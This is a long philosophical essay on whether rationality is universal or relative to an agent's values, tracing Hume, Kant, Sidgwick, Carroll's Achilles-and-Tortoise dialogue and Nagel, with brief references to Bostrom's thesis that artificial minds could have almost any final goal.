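# Is Rationality the Same for All Possible Minds, or Relative to Their Values?

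## What the question asks, and four claims it contains

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether rationality is the same for every possible mind or depends on what a mind values. Put another way, the question is whether a good enough argument could change the goals of any mind clever enough to follow it. One side thinks some goals are irrational in roughly the way an arithmetic mistake is, no matter who holds them. The other side thinks reasoning about what to do has to start from something the reasoner already cares about, so two reasoners who care about different things can both reason correctly and still choose differently. Immanuel Kant and David Hume gave these positions their first full statements in the eighteenth century, and the positions are still usually called "Kantian" and "Humean".

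The dispute belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what could make them true. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a short essay for general readers, traces the interest in non-human minds back to old questions about what gods, angels or extraterrestrials would value. Artificial minds are a recent addition. According to the essay, Humeans believe that desires can't be rationally criticized. Kantians believe that some things are worth wanting and others are not, that knowing more should change what one wants, and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge.

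That summary fairly reflects how people usually describe the dispute, but it doesn't distinguish between two claims. "Should change" is a claim about what knowledge calls for, while "will converge" is a prediction. A person could believe either one without the other, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating them as one claim.

### Beliefs, goals and kinds of rationality

A belief is supposed to fit the world, so someone who discovers that the world is not as they believed has to change the belief. With a goal, the person tries to change the world to fit it. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, give the example of a person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. This person does not drop the intention on noticing that they have not yet gone shopping; when Wednesday comes, they go. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". It is one source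 of the suspicion that reason cannot correct goals at all, since a mismatch with the facts shows that a belief is wrong but only that a goal has not been achieved yet.

Arguments often change goals that are only means to something else. A woman who wants a gin and tonic will stop wanting to pour from a bottle when she learns that it contains petrol, because she wanted to pour from it only as a means to getting her drink. The dispute is about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. They need not be grand, or even recognisably human. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that wants only to keep calculating the digits of pi.

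Agents usually care about several things, and about some more than others. A value function, which economists and decision theorists more often call a utility function, represents these preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers more strongly. The agent doesn't have to consult these numbers when choosing.

The word "rational" has several uses. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs in the way the evidence supports. Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's goals, whatever they are. In the encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps at all.

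Instrumental rationality is one kind of coherence, which philosophers use to mean a lack of conflict among an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions. To become coherent, the smoker can either stop buying cigarettes or give up the resolution to quit. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a widely discussed view on which instrumental rationality requires only that the smoker not keep both the resolution and the habit of buying cigarettes, and leaves open which to give up. If that is right, instrumental rationality can require an agent to either act on a goal or drop it, but it never settles which goals to keep.

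Substantive rationality also judges the goals themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that he will do so if and only if he forms the intention to press a certain button. If he intends to press it, his intention has a kind of coherence and his planning contains no mistake. A desire-based theory, which bases what an agent ought to do on what the agent most strongly wants, implies that he ought to intend it. He presumably ought not to on a value-based theory, which bases what an agent ought to do on what is worth wanting, regardless of anyone's desires.

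Some exchanges between the two theories in the literature are probably only verbal, with one party using "rational" for means and the other using it for ends as well. Bostrom avoids this problem by using "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and leaving "rationality" to those who want it to mean more. Once everyone agrees on the vocabulary, a disagreement remains about whether the madman has a reason not to press the button, one that holds for him as it would for anyone, or whether the rest of us merely have excellent reasons to stop him.

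### Two travellers at a bridge

Two agents can agree on the probabilities and follow the same decision rule, yet still act differently. Suppose two travellers reach an old footbridge. After inspecting it together, both give a probability of 0.7 that it will hold and 0.3 that it will fall. Both choose the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Both give staying put a value of 0.

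The eager traveller gains 10 by crossing safely and loses 10 if the bridge falls. The expected value of crossing is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4, so the eager traveller crosses. The reluctant traveller also loses 10 if the bridge falls, but gains only 2 by crossing safely. The expected value is then 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, which is worse than staying, so this traveller stays. The two share their beliefs and their rule of choice and differ only in their value functions, and neither could find an error in the other's arithmetic.

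Argument can still change what a traveller does without changing what they value. The eager traveller will cross whenever the chance of the bridge holding is better than one half, and the reluctant traveller whenever it is better than five sixths, or about 0.83. Suppose an engineer shows both of them good evidence that the chance is 0.9. Crossing is now worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8 to the reluctant traveller, who now crosses too. Much of what we call changing a person's mind about what to do may work this way, and such cases don't support the idea that argument can change final goals.

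To bear on the dispute, the example must also assume that both travellers know exactly what is on the far bank, and that the gap between 10 and 2 remains. If the reluctant traveller gained only 2 because of a mistaken belief about what is there, the difference in values would be a difference in belief, and information could remove it.

What the travellers would find there matters a good deal. If it is a village dance, practically nobody on either side of the dispute will object to the reluctant traveller's choice. Some people like dancing and others detest it, as Wallace and Kiesewetter remark, and what each has reason to do seems to vary accordingly. (They add that it is far from obvious that desires ultimately explain the difference.) A believer in universal reason can say that everyone has reason to seek harmless enjoyment and that people find it in different places. If the dance is replaced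 with an injured stranger whom either traveller could save, and the numbers stay the same, the calculation comes out exactly as before. Yet many people will now feel that a value of 2 is a mistake. The philosophical question is whether it is a mistake in reasoning, which any reasoner who held that value would be making, or a failing of some other sort, such as coldness.

So the statement that "what is rational depends on what you value" has a modest reading, which almost everyone can accept, and a bold one, on which an agent's values can be rationally criticized only by appeal to the agent's other values and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* offers the schema "Y is relative to X", in which a relativist has to specify both Y and X and explain the link between them. In the bold reading, Y is the rational choice and X is the agent's values. The rule for deriving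 the choice from the values is not relative to anything, and both travellers used it.

### Four claims

When people say that reason is universal, they may have in mind any of the following.

Persuasion claim: Some argument would win the assent of every possible mind that heard it.

Validity claim: Some norms of reasoning apply to every reasoner, whether or not it accepts them.

Ends claim: Among the norms that apply to every reasoner are some that require or forbid particular final goals.

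Convergence claim: Capable minds that learn and reflect would in fact tend towards similar final goals.

The persuasion and convergence claims are about what minds would do, while the validity and ends claims are about which standards hold for them. The same distinction appears in older debates about culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism separates the descriptive thesis that groups in fact have different standards from the normative thesis that a standard is correct only relative to a group. If two groups have different standards, both could be right, or only one, or neither.

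Of the four claims, only the ends claim straightforwardly entails another. If some norms that bind every reasoner concern goals, then some norms bind every reasoner, which is the validity claim. The reverse does not follow, because someone might hold that every reasoner ought to avoid contradicting itself but that no norm that binds every reasoner concerns goals.

A valid proof can fail to persuade people. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, for example, proves that there are more real numbers than counting numbers. Suppose someone offers a complete list of the real numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals. We can construct a new decimal that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on. The new number differs from every number on the list, so the list was not complete, and the same method works on any list. Mathematicians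 regard the proof as about as secure as proofs get. Yet the logician Hodges (1998) dedicates his essay *An Editor Recalls Some Hopeless Papers* to the two dozen or so people whose refutations of it had reached him as a referee or editor over some twenty years, all of which he found unpublishable. A more patient teacher might have persuaded these people, but the case shows that we don't stop calling a proof valid when somebody rejects it.

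An argument also wouldn't become valid just because every mind accepted it. We can at least imagine a fallacy that convinced every mind, and it would still be a fallacy.

Agreement about goals can likewise arise without argument. People who grew up in the same monastery may all come to value silence, and a thousand artificial minds that inherit their goals from a single original will all want the same thing, although no one gave them a reason to want it. The convergence claim requires more than this, since it concerns what happens to capable minds when they learn and reflect, presumably from many starting points. But even then, something other than a compelling argument might cause them to agree. The claim also doesn't specify which goals they would end up with. Oxford University Press's essay raises the possibility that superintelligent minds would converge on some higher purpose in which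 human beings do not matter.

The madman with the button shows that the ends claim could be true without the convergence claim. If some norm forbids his goal, that doesn't imply he will stop pressing the button. Bostrom allows for a similar possibility. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and thereby be motivated to act on, a formidable planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

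The persuasion claim also falls short of answering the question at the head of this section, because a mind can accept an argument without changing its goals. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they ought to get back to work. Even if every mind accepted an argument, some might permanently go on pursuing what they pursued before. Getting from assent to new goals requires a further premise about how judgement moves the will, and that premise is disputed.

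### What each side needs

The view that reason about goals is universal needs the ends claim, and therefore the validity claim, but it does not strictly need the other two. A botched sum is wrong even if the person who did it will not listen, and a goal could likewise be contrary to reason even if the agent never gives it up. One reason to ask for more is that a requirement of reason seems strange if an agent could never come to act on it by reasoning. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter, even philosophers who think that reasons are independent of an agent's prior motives typically agree that an agent who has a reason must be able to become motivated by reflecting on it. But this is much weaker than saying that every mind that heard the argument would become motivated.

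The value-relative side needs to deny only the ends claim. It can keep the validity claim, and most of its defenders do. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that the principle "take the necessary means to your ends" is itself an objective norm, because it is supposed to apply to people whether or not they want to comply with it. Most Humeans, like Kantians, accept requirements of coherence. A philosopher who also rejected the validity claim would be a sceptic about all practical reason, and could not fault even a person who wants to quit smoking but keeps buying cigarettes. The value-relative side can also accept the convergence claim, provided that it treats the shared goals as an effect of how minds develop and not as a requirement of reason.

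For this reason, thinkers seldom accept all four claims or reject all four. Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, denies the persuasion claim. He allows that some arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human, but the claim covers every possible mind, so a single exception is enough to defeat it. (Restricting the claim to rational minds could protect it, but would make it empty if "rational" meant only "disposed to accept the argument".) He concludes that validity and rationality, whatever they consist in, cannot rest on an argument that compels everyone, not that validity is a matter of taste. Bostrom takes no stand on whether some goals are contrary to reason. He argues only that great intelligence could in principle accompany almost any goal, and someone can accept this and still hold the ends claim.

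## Whether reason can set ends: Hume, Kant and Sidgwick, 1739 to 1907

Whether reason can forbid a final goal depends partly on what reason is. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued against a long tradition that praised people for letting reason rule their passions. By "passions" he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger. He tried to show that reason alone never moves anyone to act and cannot oppose a passion.

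Hume thought reasoning comes in two kinds. We can compare ideas, as in mathematics, or we can work out from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Likewise, a person who cared about neither a cause nor its effect would have no interest in the connection between them. So for Hume, reasoning directs desires we already have and does not produce new ones by itself. He adds that only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back. If reason cannot supply impulses, it cannot resist them, and he concludes that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

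All of this concerns what moves people, so it doesn't refute the ends claim even if it is right. But Hume has another argument, which does bear on whether a desire can be contrary to reason:

1. Something can be contrary to reason only if it represents the world, and represents it wrongly.
2. A passion represents nothing.
3. So a passion cannot be false.
4. So no passion is, in itself, contrary to reason.

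A belief that it is raining represents the weather, so it is false if the weather is dry. According to Hume, anger is a state a person is in, and it no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

Hume allows that we call a passion unreasonable in two cases. A person may fear or hope for something that does not exist, or may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that will not achieve the end. Both cases involve a false belief, and Hume insists that strictly speaking only the belief is unreasonable. If he longs for a fruit and is then convinced that it doesn't taste good, the longing stops. (The engineer changed the reluctant traveller's mind about crossing the bridge in much the same way.) Without a false belief, Hume sees no error. It is not contrary to reason, he writes, "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my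 finger". He adds that he could just as reasonably choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good. People usually quote only the first example, which makes him sound like a defender of selfishness.

Hume also explains why people so often feel that reason has overruled a desire. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children are calm desires, instinctive in humans, and they usually cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. What we call strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones. If Hume is right, widespread human agreement about caring for children is weak evidence for the convergence claim. The agreement would come from a shared instinct, and we would have no reason to expect it in a mind that lacked the instinct.

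### Whether Hume left room for means-end reasoning

Philosophers now commonly use "Humean" for the view that practical reason consists in finding and taking the means to one's ends. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume did not hold this view, because he denied that practical reasoning exists. Suppose someone wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, and has no competing desire, yet feels no inclination to fetch it. Most modern Humeans would call this person irrational. On Millgram's reading, Hume would not, because the person has made no mistake about the facts.

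The text gives this reading considerable support. Hume's exception for badly chosen means covers a person who misjudges causes and effects, but not one who sees the right means and ignores them. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, knows of no passage where Hume explicitly says that ignoring them is compatible with reason, but thinks it plainly follows from what he says about passions and actions. Other interpreters disagree. Kong's *Hume and practical reason* (2013) attributes the sceptical reading to Kantian assumptions about what practical reason must be, and finds in Hume a broader kind of practical reasoning, in which people articulate and evaluate character traits and values together. *Humean Rationality* (2025) also finds normative elements in Hume's theory. *The Passions of David Hume*, a short abstract, points to a passage elsewhere in the *Treatise* where Hume calls the passions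 "blind" and in need of reason's direction.

On either reading, Hume rejects the ends claim. The dispute is over whether he also rejects the validity claim for action. This matters because Kantians challenge modern Humeans over the principle that one ought to take the means to one's ends. The principle is supposed to bind agents whatever they desire, so its authority can't come from any particular desire. Kantians ask on what ground a Humean who accepts one requirement of this kind can refuse to consider others. Christine Korsgaard goes further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), arguing that we can't be required to take the means to our ends unless norms also direct us to adopt certain ends.

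Finlay replies on Hume's behalf by giving up the principle. He thinks that a command of reason must be one that an agent can violate and can reasonably be expected to follow, and that no version of the principle meets both conditions. Suppose a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it. Reason surely doesn't require him to steal it, so the principle has to let him drop the goal instead. But suppose someone else values world peace and believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. He will not pursue peace that way, and it would be unreasonable to demand that he stop valuing it. So the principle must apply only to goals that an agent wills, not to everything he desires. But if willing a goal simply means actively pursuing it, it is hard to see how anyone could violate the principle by willing a goal and failing to pursue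 it.

This position is consistent, but those who hold it must give up any complaint against the smoker who keeps buying cigarettes. Humeans who keep the principle can be consistent too. They must grant that some requirements can hold regardless of desire, since they accept one, but each further requirement still needs its own argument.

### Whether Hume's premises beg the question

Millgram thinks they do. A reader who believes in practical reasoning will not grant that all reasoning is mathematical or empirical, since practical reasoning would be a third kind. Such a reader will also not grant that passions represent nothing. Fear of a dog, for example, seems both to represent the dog as dangerous and to prompt the frightened person to run.

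On Millgram's account, Hume found the premises obvious because of his theory of how thoughts come to be about things. Hume took ideas to be something like mental pictures, which represent objects by resembling them. Two pictures of the same scene can differ only in something like brightness, which Hume called "vivacity". He had already used degrees of vivacity to separate beliefs from memories and imaginings. Desires had no place on this scale, because making a belief more or less vivid doesn't turn it into a desire. Hume therefore had to treat desires as states that represent nothing. He later withdrew the claim that ideas of the same object differ only in vivacity, and Millgram observes that the arguments which depended on it have no successors in Hume's second *Enquiry*. Since few philosophers still accept the picture theory, Millgram concludes that modern philosophers cannot borrow Hume's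 arguments, even in a slightly modified form.

That conclusion is probably too strong. A Humean can drop the claim that desires represent nothing and appeal to direction of fit instead. The desire of the madman with the button represents a nuclear war, but not as already happening, so peace doesn't make the desire false. The Humean can therefore still hold that desires cannot be false. But to conclude that they cannot be contrary to reason, the Humean also needs the premise that something is contrary to reason only if it is false or depends on a falsehood. Hume assumes this more than he argues for it, and Kant denied it.

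### Kant's two kinds of imperative

Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*, distinguishes two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something the agent wills or might will, and takes that goal for granted. Kant says that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are of equal value in so far as each achieves its purpose. An agent can always escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the goal. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, whatever the agent's goals, so giving up a goal does not release the agent from it.

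Kant thinks that all rational beings with needs share one goal, happiness, but he doesn't try to derive morality from it. He argues that nobody can say definitely what would make them happy (a person who wishes for a long life may get a long and miserable one), and that advice about how to become happy would in any case only be advice about means. For Kant, reason doesn't require a goal just because every agent happens to have it.

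Kant's case for extending the moral law beyond human beings starts from what people ordinarily mean by duty. If it is wrong to lie, he argues, it is wrong with absolute necessity, and not only for people who happen to dislike lying. A rule derived from human feelings could not have this necessity, because those feelings might have been different. So a moral law must come from reason alone, and must therefore hold for every being that has reason. Kant acknowledges that this argument establishes only what duty would have to be like, and leaves open whether there is any. A Humean can accept the argument and still conclude that, because morality does depend on human feeling, it does not hold for every rational being.

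Kant also doesn't predict that rational beings will obey the moral law. A perfectly good will, such as God's, would do what is good by its own nature, so "ought" would not apply to it. Beings with inclinations ought to do what they would do if reason determined their actions without hindrance. Perfectly rational wills would therefore agree, but this is much weaker than the convergence claim, because a capable mind may have inclinations that hinder its reason.

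### The false promise and the charge of emptiness

Kant tries to derive what a categorical imperative commands from the concept alone. Such an imperative cannot depend on a particular goal that an agent might lack, since it would then be hypothetical. It can therefore require only that the agent's maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, be fit to serve as a law for everyone. Kant's formula is that one must act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to be a universal law.

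Kant describes a man whose maxim is to borrow whenever he is short of money and promise repayment, although he knows he will never be able to repay. The man then imagines that everyone in difficulty does the same, as if by a law of nature. Nobody would believe such promises, and lenders would laugh at them, so he could not use one to borrow money. Because his maxim would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, he may not act on it. Kant separates this test from a worry about getting caught, since a false promise might turn out very well for the man who makes it and still fail the test.

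In *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1820), G. W. F. Hegel objected that Kant's formula is empty. He argued that a world without property involves no contradiction, so theft contradicts something only if we already assume that property ought to exist. One can say the same about promises, since a world in which nobody made them would be inconvenient but possible.

A Kantian can reply that Hegel misidentifies the contradiction, which is between two things the borrower wills. He wills to get money by making a promise, and he also wills a world in which nobody can get money that way. These conflict whether or not promising is a good institution. Kant's wording supports this reading, since he says that universal false promising would make impossible both the promise and the end the man hoped to achieve by it.

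The answer works for false promises, but it shows how little the test excludes. The test rules out policies that succeed only because other people don't follow them, and some of these are harmless. A man who dines at five because the restaurant is empty then could not do so if everybody dined at five. (Perhaps his real maxim is to avoid crowds, which everyone could follow by spreading out. But then the result depends heavily on how we describe a maxim, and liars can redescribe theirs too.) Some terrible goals pass the test because they don't depend on anyone else's restraint. If the madman's maxim is to start a nuclear war whenever he can, the war would only come sooner if everyone shared it. Bostrom's imaginary agent that counts grains of sand would not run into a contradiction either if all other agents counted sand.

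Even when everyone could follow a maxim without contradiction, Kant asks whether an agent could will that everyone follow it. A prosperous man who resolves never to help anyone can imagine a world where no one helps anyone. But Kant argues that he cannot will such a world, because he may one day need help himself and would have deprived himself of it. This argument has some force for human beings. It is much less clear that it applies to every rational being, since a mind that needed nothing from others, or cared little about its own survival, could will such a world without conflict.

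Another version of the imperative would forbid the madman's goal outright. It requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. Here Kant does make the ends claim, because he holds that every agent must value rational beings. He argues that each person necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, that every other rational being does the same on the same rational ground, and that rational nature is therefore an end for everyone. But two chess players can each aim to win without having to aim at the other's victory, so Kant has to show that my ground for valuing my own existence is also a ground for me to value yours. He calls the step to other rational beings a postulate and refers the reader to the final part of the book for its basis.

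### Acting under the idea of freedom

In that final part Kant tries to show that the moral law does hold for us. He argues that a being that reasons about what to do must regard itself as the author of its principles, and so can act only under the idea that it is free. Similarly, someone who knows that a drug produced one of his conclusions can no longer regard it as his own judgement. Kant doesn't claim to have proved that a reasoning being is free, but he argues that a being that can act only under this idea falls under the same laws as one that is free.

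Kant argues that a free will cannot take its law from outside itself, and he counts its inclinations as outside it. It must therefore give itself the law, which he calls autonomy. With every inclination set aside, the only law it can give itself is that its maxims should be fit to be universal laws. On this argument, the moral law holds for every rational being that has a will.

Kant worries that he has argued in a circle. Perhaps we think of ourselves as free only because we already think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then use freedom to explain those laws. He answers that we can look at ourselves from two points of view. As parts of the world we perceive, we follow natural laws and have inclinations. But our reason is active in a way that goes beyond anything the senses provide, so we must also count ourselves as members of an "intelligible world" whose laws come from reason alone.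 If we belonged only to that world, we would always act morally. Since we belong to both, the moral law appears to us as an "ought".

The claim about the reasoner's point of view is the most persuasive part of this argument, and it lends some support to the validity claim. A mind could hardly reason while treating every standard of reasoning as an outside force. It is harder to get from there to morality. The sand counter might regard counting sand as its own principle and resent any interference with its thinking. Kant would answer that it is merely obeying an inclination. But this assumes that a will must set aside all the goals it was born with before it counts as free, and a Humean would ask what basis for choosing it would have left. The intelligible world is not much help, because Kant admits that we know nothing further about it and that the objective reality of freedom is doubtful.

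By 1788, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant had stopped trying to derive the moral law from freedom. He called our consciousness of the law a "fact of reason", which we cannot deduce from anything more basic, and argued that we know we are free because we know the law binds us. He imagines a prince who threatens to execute a man unless he gives false testimony against someone honest. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, and he knows this because he knows that he ought to.

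Many readers have seen this as a retreat, and later Kantians have often returned to arguing from agency. The new starting point is at least something many people recognise in themselves, but it gives Kant very little to say to a mind that reports no such consciousness. He did not expect to meet such a mind, having already claimed in the *Groundwork* that even the worst villain, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were honest and kind when shown examples of honesty and kindness. If that is true of human villains, Hume could explain it by calm passions.

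### Sidgwick and the egoist

Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, and so believed that everyone ought to aim at the greatest happiness of all. His main book, *The Methods of Ethics*, first appeared in 1874 and reached its seventh edition in 1907. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Henry Sidgwick* credits it with setting the agenda for most twentieth-century debates between utilitarians and their critics. In it, Sidgwick asks how one could prove utilitarianism to an egoist, who thinks that the ultimate end of his conduct is his own happiness. He finds the request odd, because the proof has to start from principles the egoist accepts, or it is not addressed to him, yet its conclusion has to overrule them. He thinks the best one can hope for is an argument that grants that the egoist's principle is valid up to a point and shows that a more comprehensive principle must complete it.

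Whether such an argument is available depends on what the egoist claims. Suppose he claims that his happiness is good not only for him but from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. Sidgwick can then reply that, from that point of view, the egoist's happiness cannot matter more than the equal happiness of anyone else. If the egoist pursues his own happiness because it is part of what is good, he has the same reason to pursue everyone's, so his own principle leads to utilitarianism.

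But the egoist may say only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end. Sidgwick concedes that the argument cannot then persuade him, because nobody can prove that the difference between his own happiness and another person's is not all-important for him. The utilitarian can still show him that honesty and kindness usually promote his own happiness. This may improve his behaviour, but it does not change his ultimate end, since he will value the general happiness only as a means to his own.

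G. E. Moore thought that Sidgwick had conceded too much to egoism. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he complains that Sidgwick never defines phrases such as "the ultimate rational end for himself", and calls it absurd to conclude that egoism is rational. For Moore, whatever is good is good absolutely, so if my happiness is good, everyone has a reason to promote it. This argument works against an egoist who makes claims about what is good, but a stricter egoist can avoid the word and say that each person ought to pursue his own happiness. That rule is the same for everyone and involves no contradiction, although people who follow it will often obstruct one another.

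Sidgwick argues that if a utilitarian must explain why anyone should sacrifice his own happiness for another person's, the strict egoist should have to explain why anyone should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. This is especially hard for those who agree with Hume that there is no permanent self, only a connected series of experiences. They must explain why one part of the series should be concerned with a later part any more than with someone else's series. Sidgwick doesn't press the point, because people don't ordinarily think they need reasons to pursue their own interests. Nor does the challenge refute egoism, since a person could respond by caring only about the present, and Hume had already said that preferring one's lesser good is not contrary to reason.

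In the book's concluding chapter, Sidgwick admitted that it seemed self-evidently reasonable to him to seek one's own greatest happiness, and equally reasonable to aim at the happiness of all. These aims would never conflict if doing one's duty always made one happiest, as it would in a world where a just God rewarded virtue, but he did not think ethics alone could establish that we live in such a world. He called this problem the dualism of practical reason. It is a difficulty even for someone who accepts the ends claim, since reason might require every agent to have two final goals and provide no way to choose between them when they conflict. Sidgwick thought that in such cases the agent would act on whichever non-rational impulses were stronger.

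## Whether logic and evidence can compel every reasoner, 1895 to 2022

Sidgwick thought that a proof addressed to an egoist has to start from principles the egoist accepts. But a listener might accept every premise of an argument and still not accept its conclusion, as Lewis Carroll imagined in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that the dialogue received no reply in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a paradox he published the year before. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

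### Achilles and the Tortoise

The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down part of a proof from Euclid, with two premises and a conclusion:

(A) Things equal to some third thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to some third thing.

(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that a reader might accept A and B and yet not accept that Z is true if they are. He asks Achilles to treat him as such a reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z. The conversation then goes as follows:

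1. Achilles asks him to accept C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, once Achilles has written C down with the other premises.
2. Achilles says that Z now follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, which he might not accept. So Achilles asks him to grant D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants it.
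3. Achilles announces that logic will now take the Tortoise by the throat. The Tortoise answers that whatever logic tells him is worth writing down, and Achilles has to add E, which states that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise counts 1,001 steps so far, with several million to go.

Adding premises cannot help Achilles, because the Tortoise accepts every one. Each new premise states that the earlier ones imply Z, but the Tortoise still has to infer Z from the longer list. Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, describes the usual lesson, which is that a rule of inference is a different kind of thing from a premise. *Modus ponens*, for example, is the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". Following the rule means making that inference, and agreeing to another statement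 is no substitute. In the 1940s Gilbert Ryle described a pupil who accepts such rules in theory but does not apply them. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to move from some truths to others, rather than knowing an extra truth.

Engel separates three questions: whether A and B imply Z, whether it is reasonable for the Tortoise to believe Z if he has good reason to believe A and B, and what is supposed to move his mind to believe Z. The Tortoise could answer yes to the first two and still not believe Z. The validity claim depends only on those two, so the dialogue does not undermine it. The persuasion claim requires an argument that is certain to move him, which Achilles does not have.

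Some philosophers doubt that such a Tortoise is possible. Max Black, whom Engel quotes, thought that if we say someone understands and accepts P and "if P then Q" but does not accept Q, we have described nothing. Perhaps the Tortoise is insincere, or does not understand "if". Black may well be right about inferences this short. But even then, the persuasion claim holds only for minds that already reason by *modus ponens*, and a mind that did not would be just as hard to persuade.

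It may even be impossible to teach such a mind the rule by stating it. Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, discusses an argument to this effect that Romina Padro developed from unpublished work by Saul Kripke. Suppose someone believes that everything takes up space, but has never inferred anything about a particular object from a statement about everything. We tell this person that whatever holds of everything holds of each thing. To apply this rule to an atom, the person must go from a statement about all cases to a statement about one case, which is the kind of inference they do not make. Besson objects that ordinary reasoning doesn't work by applying general rules. People who believe that it is day, and that if it is day it is light, can conclude that it is light without consulting a principle about all such arguments. Even if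 she is right about how we reason, her objection does not give Achilles another argument to use with the Tortoise.

Achilles also overstates what logic requires. Harman (1984) points out that reasoning often leads people to abandon beliefs as well as add them, and that logical principles are not directly rules for revising beliefs. A reader who accepts A and B but then measures the sides and finds them unequal may reasonably give up B. Logic rules out accepting A and B while denying Z, but it doesn't determine which of the three to change, much as coherence let the smoker either stop buying cigarettes or drop the resolution.

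The difference between rules and premises also matters when people seem to reason by a different logic. Epstein (2010), in *The Diviner and the Scientist*, considers diviners in Shang dynasty China, who heated tortoise shells or the shoulder blades of cattle and read the cracks. A diviner concludes from a pattern of cracks that the king should not go hunting the next day. He may be following a special rule that leads from cracks to forecasts, or he may be applying ordinary *modus ponens* to an unstated premise, "if the cracks look like this, the king should not hunt". In the second case, his logic is the same as ours and we disagree only about the premise. An odd conclusion is therefore weak evidence that a mind reasons by different rules.

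### Whether anyone can argue against logic

A relativist could accept all this and say that *modus ponens* is just a habit of our species. We cannot defend the rule without circularity if every defence has to use it. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, acknowledge the appeal of saying that justification has to stop somewhere and that a basic rule is a plausible place to stop, but they do not find this satisfactory. Someone who reasons that rain makes the street wet, that the street is wet, and that it therefore rained could also call their rule basic.

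In *The Last Word*, Nagel (1997) argues that logic is more than an arbitrary stopping place. A critic who says that a form of reasoning has no objective validity must give reasons, or we have no cause to take the criticism seriously, and we can assess those reasons only by reasoning. A critic who objects that this begs the question is assuming that we could suspend judgement about reasoning while we weighed the case for and against it, and Nagel holds that there is no such neutral position.

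The same difficulty arises for a critic who argues from science that evolution gave us our logical habits and could have given us others. This is a claim about the world, and the critic reached it by inference from evidence. Nagel concludes that we can never examine all our thinking from the outside, because we always use some of it to do the examining. He also rejects the compromise that 2 + 2 = 4 "for us". The thought is about numbers and does not mention us, and he thinks it misrepresents the thought to say it really rests on our inability to think otherwise.

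Nagel's argument supports the validity claim for logic but not the persuasion claim, because it works against people who argue, and the Tortoise doesn't argue. He offers no reason to doubt the step to Z. He just doesn't take it, so he never relies on what he rejects. Nagel credits reason with "universal authority", but a person can have authority over others without the power to make them obey.

In *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*, A. W. Moore sympathises with Nagel's aim but finds gaps in his argument. Even if we must use logic to discuss logic, the logic we use might reflect our own point of view. A critic may also be able to examine a rule without using it. For example, a believer in classical logic could discuss it using a non-classical logic. Nagel can reply that the critic is still using some logic. But if "logic" covers whatever anyone uses to think about an issue, two reasoners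 could both use logic without sharing a single rule.

A. W. Moore also distinguishes a language in which *modus ponens* is invalid from one that lacks the inference because it lacks the relevant concepts. He agrees with Nagel that nothing could count as a language where it was invalid, but thinks that people could express thoughts in a language that lacked it. If he is right, defenders of its validity should say that *modus ponens* is correct for any mind that has the concept "if", and that a mind without the concept would not be breaking the rule.

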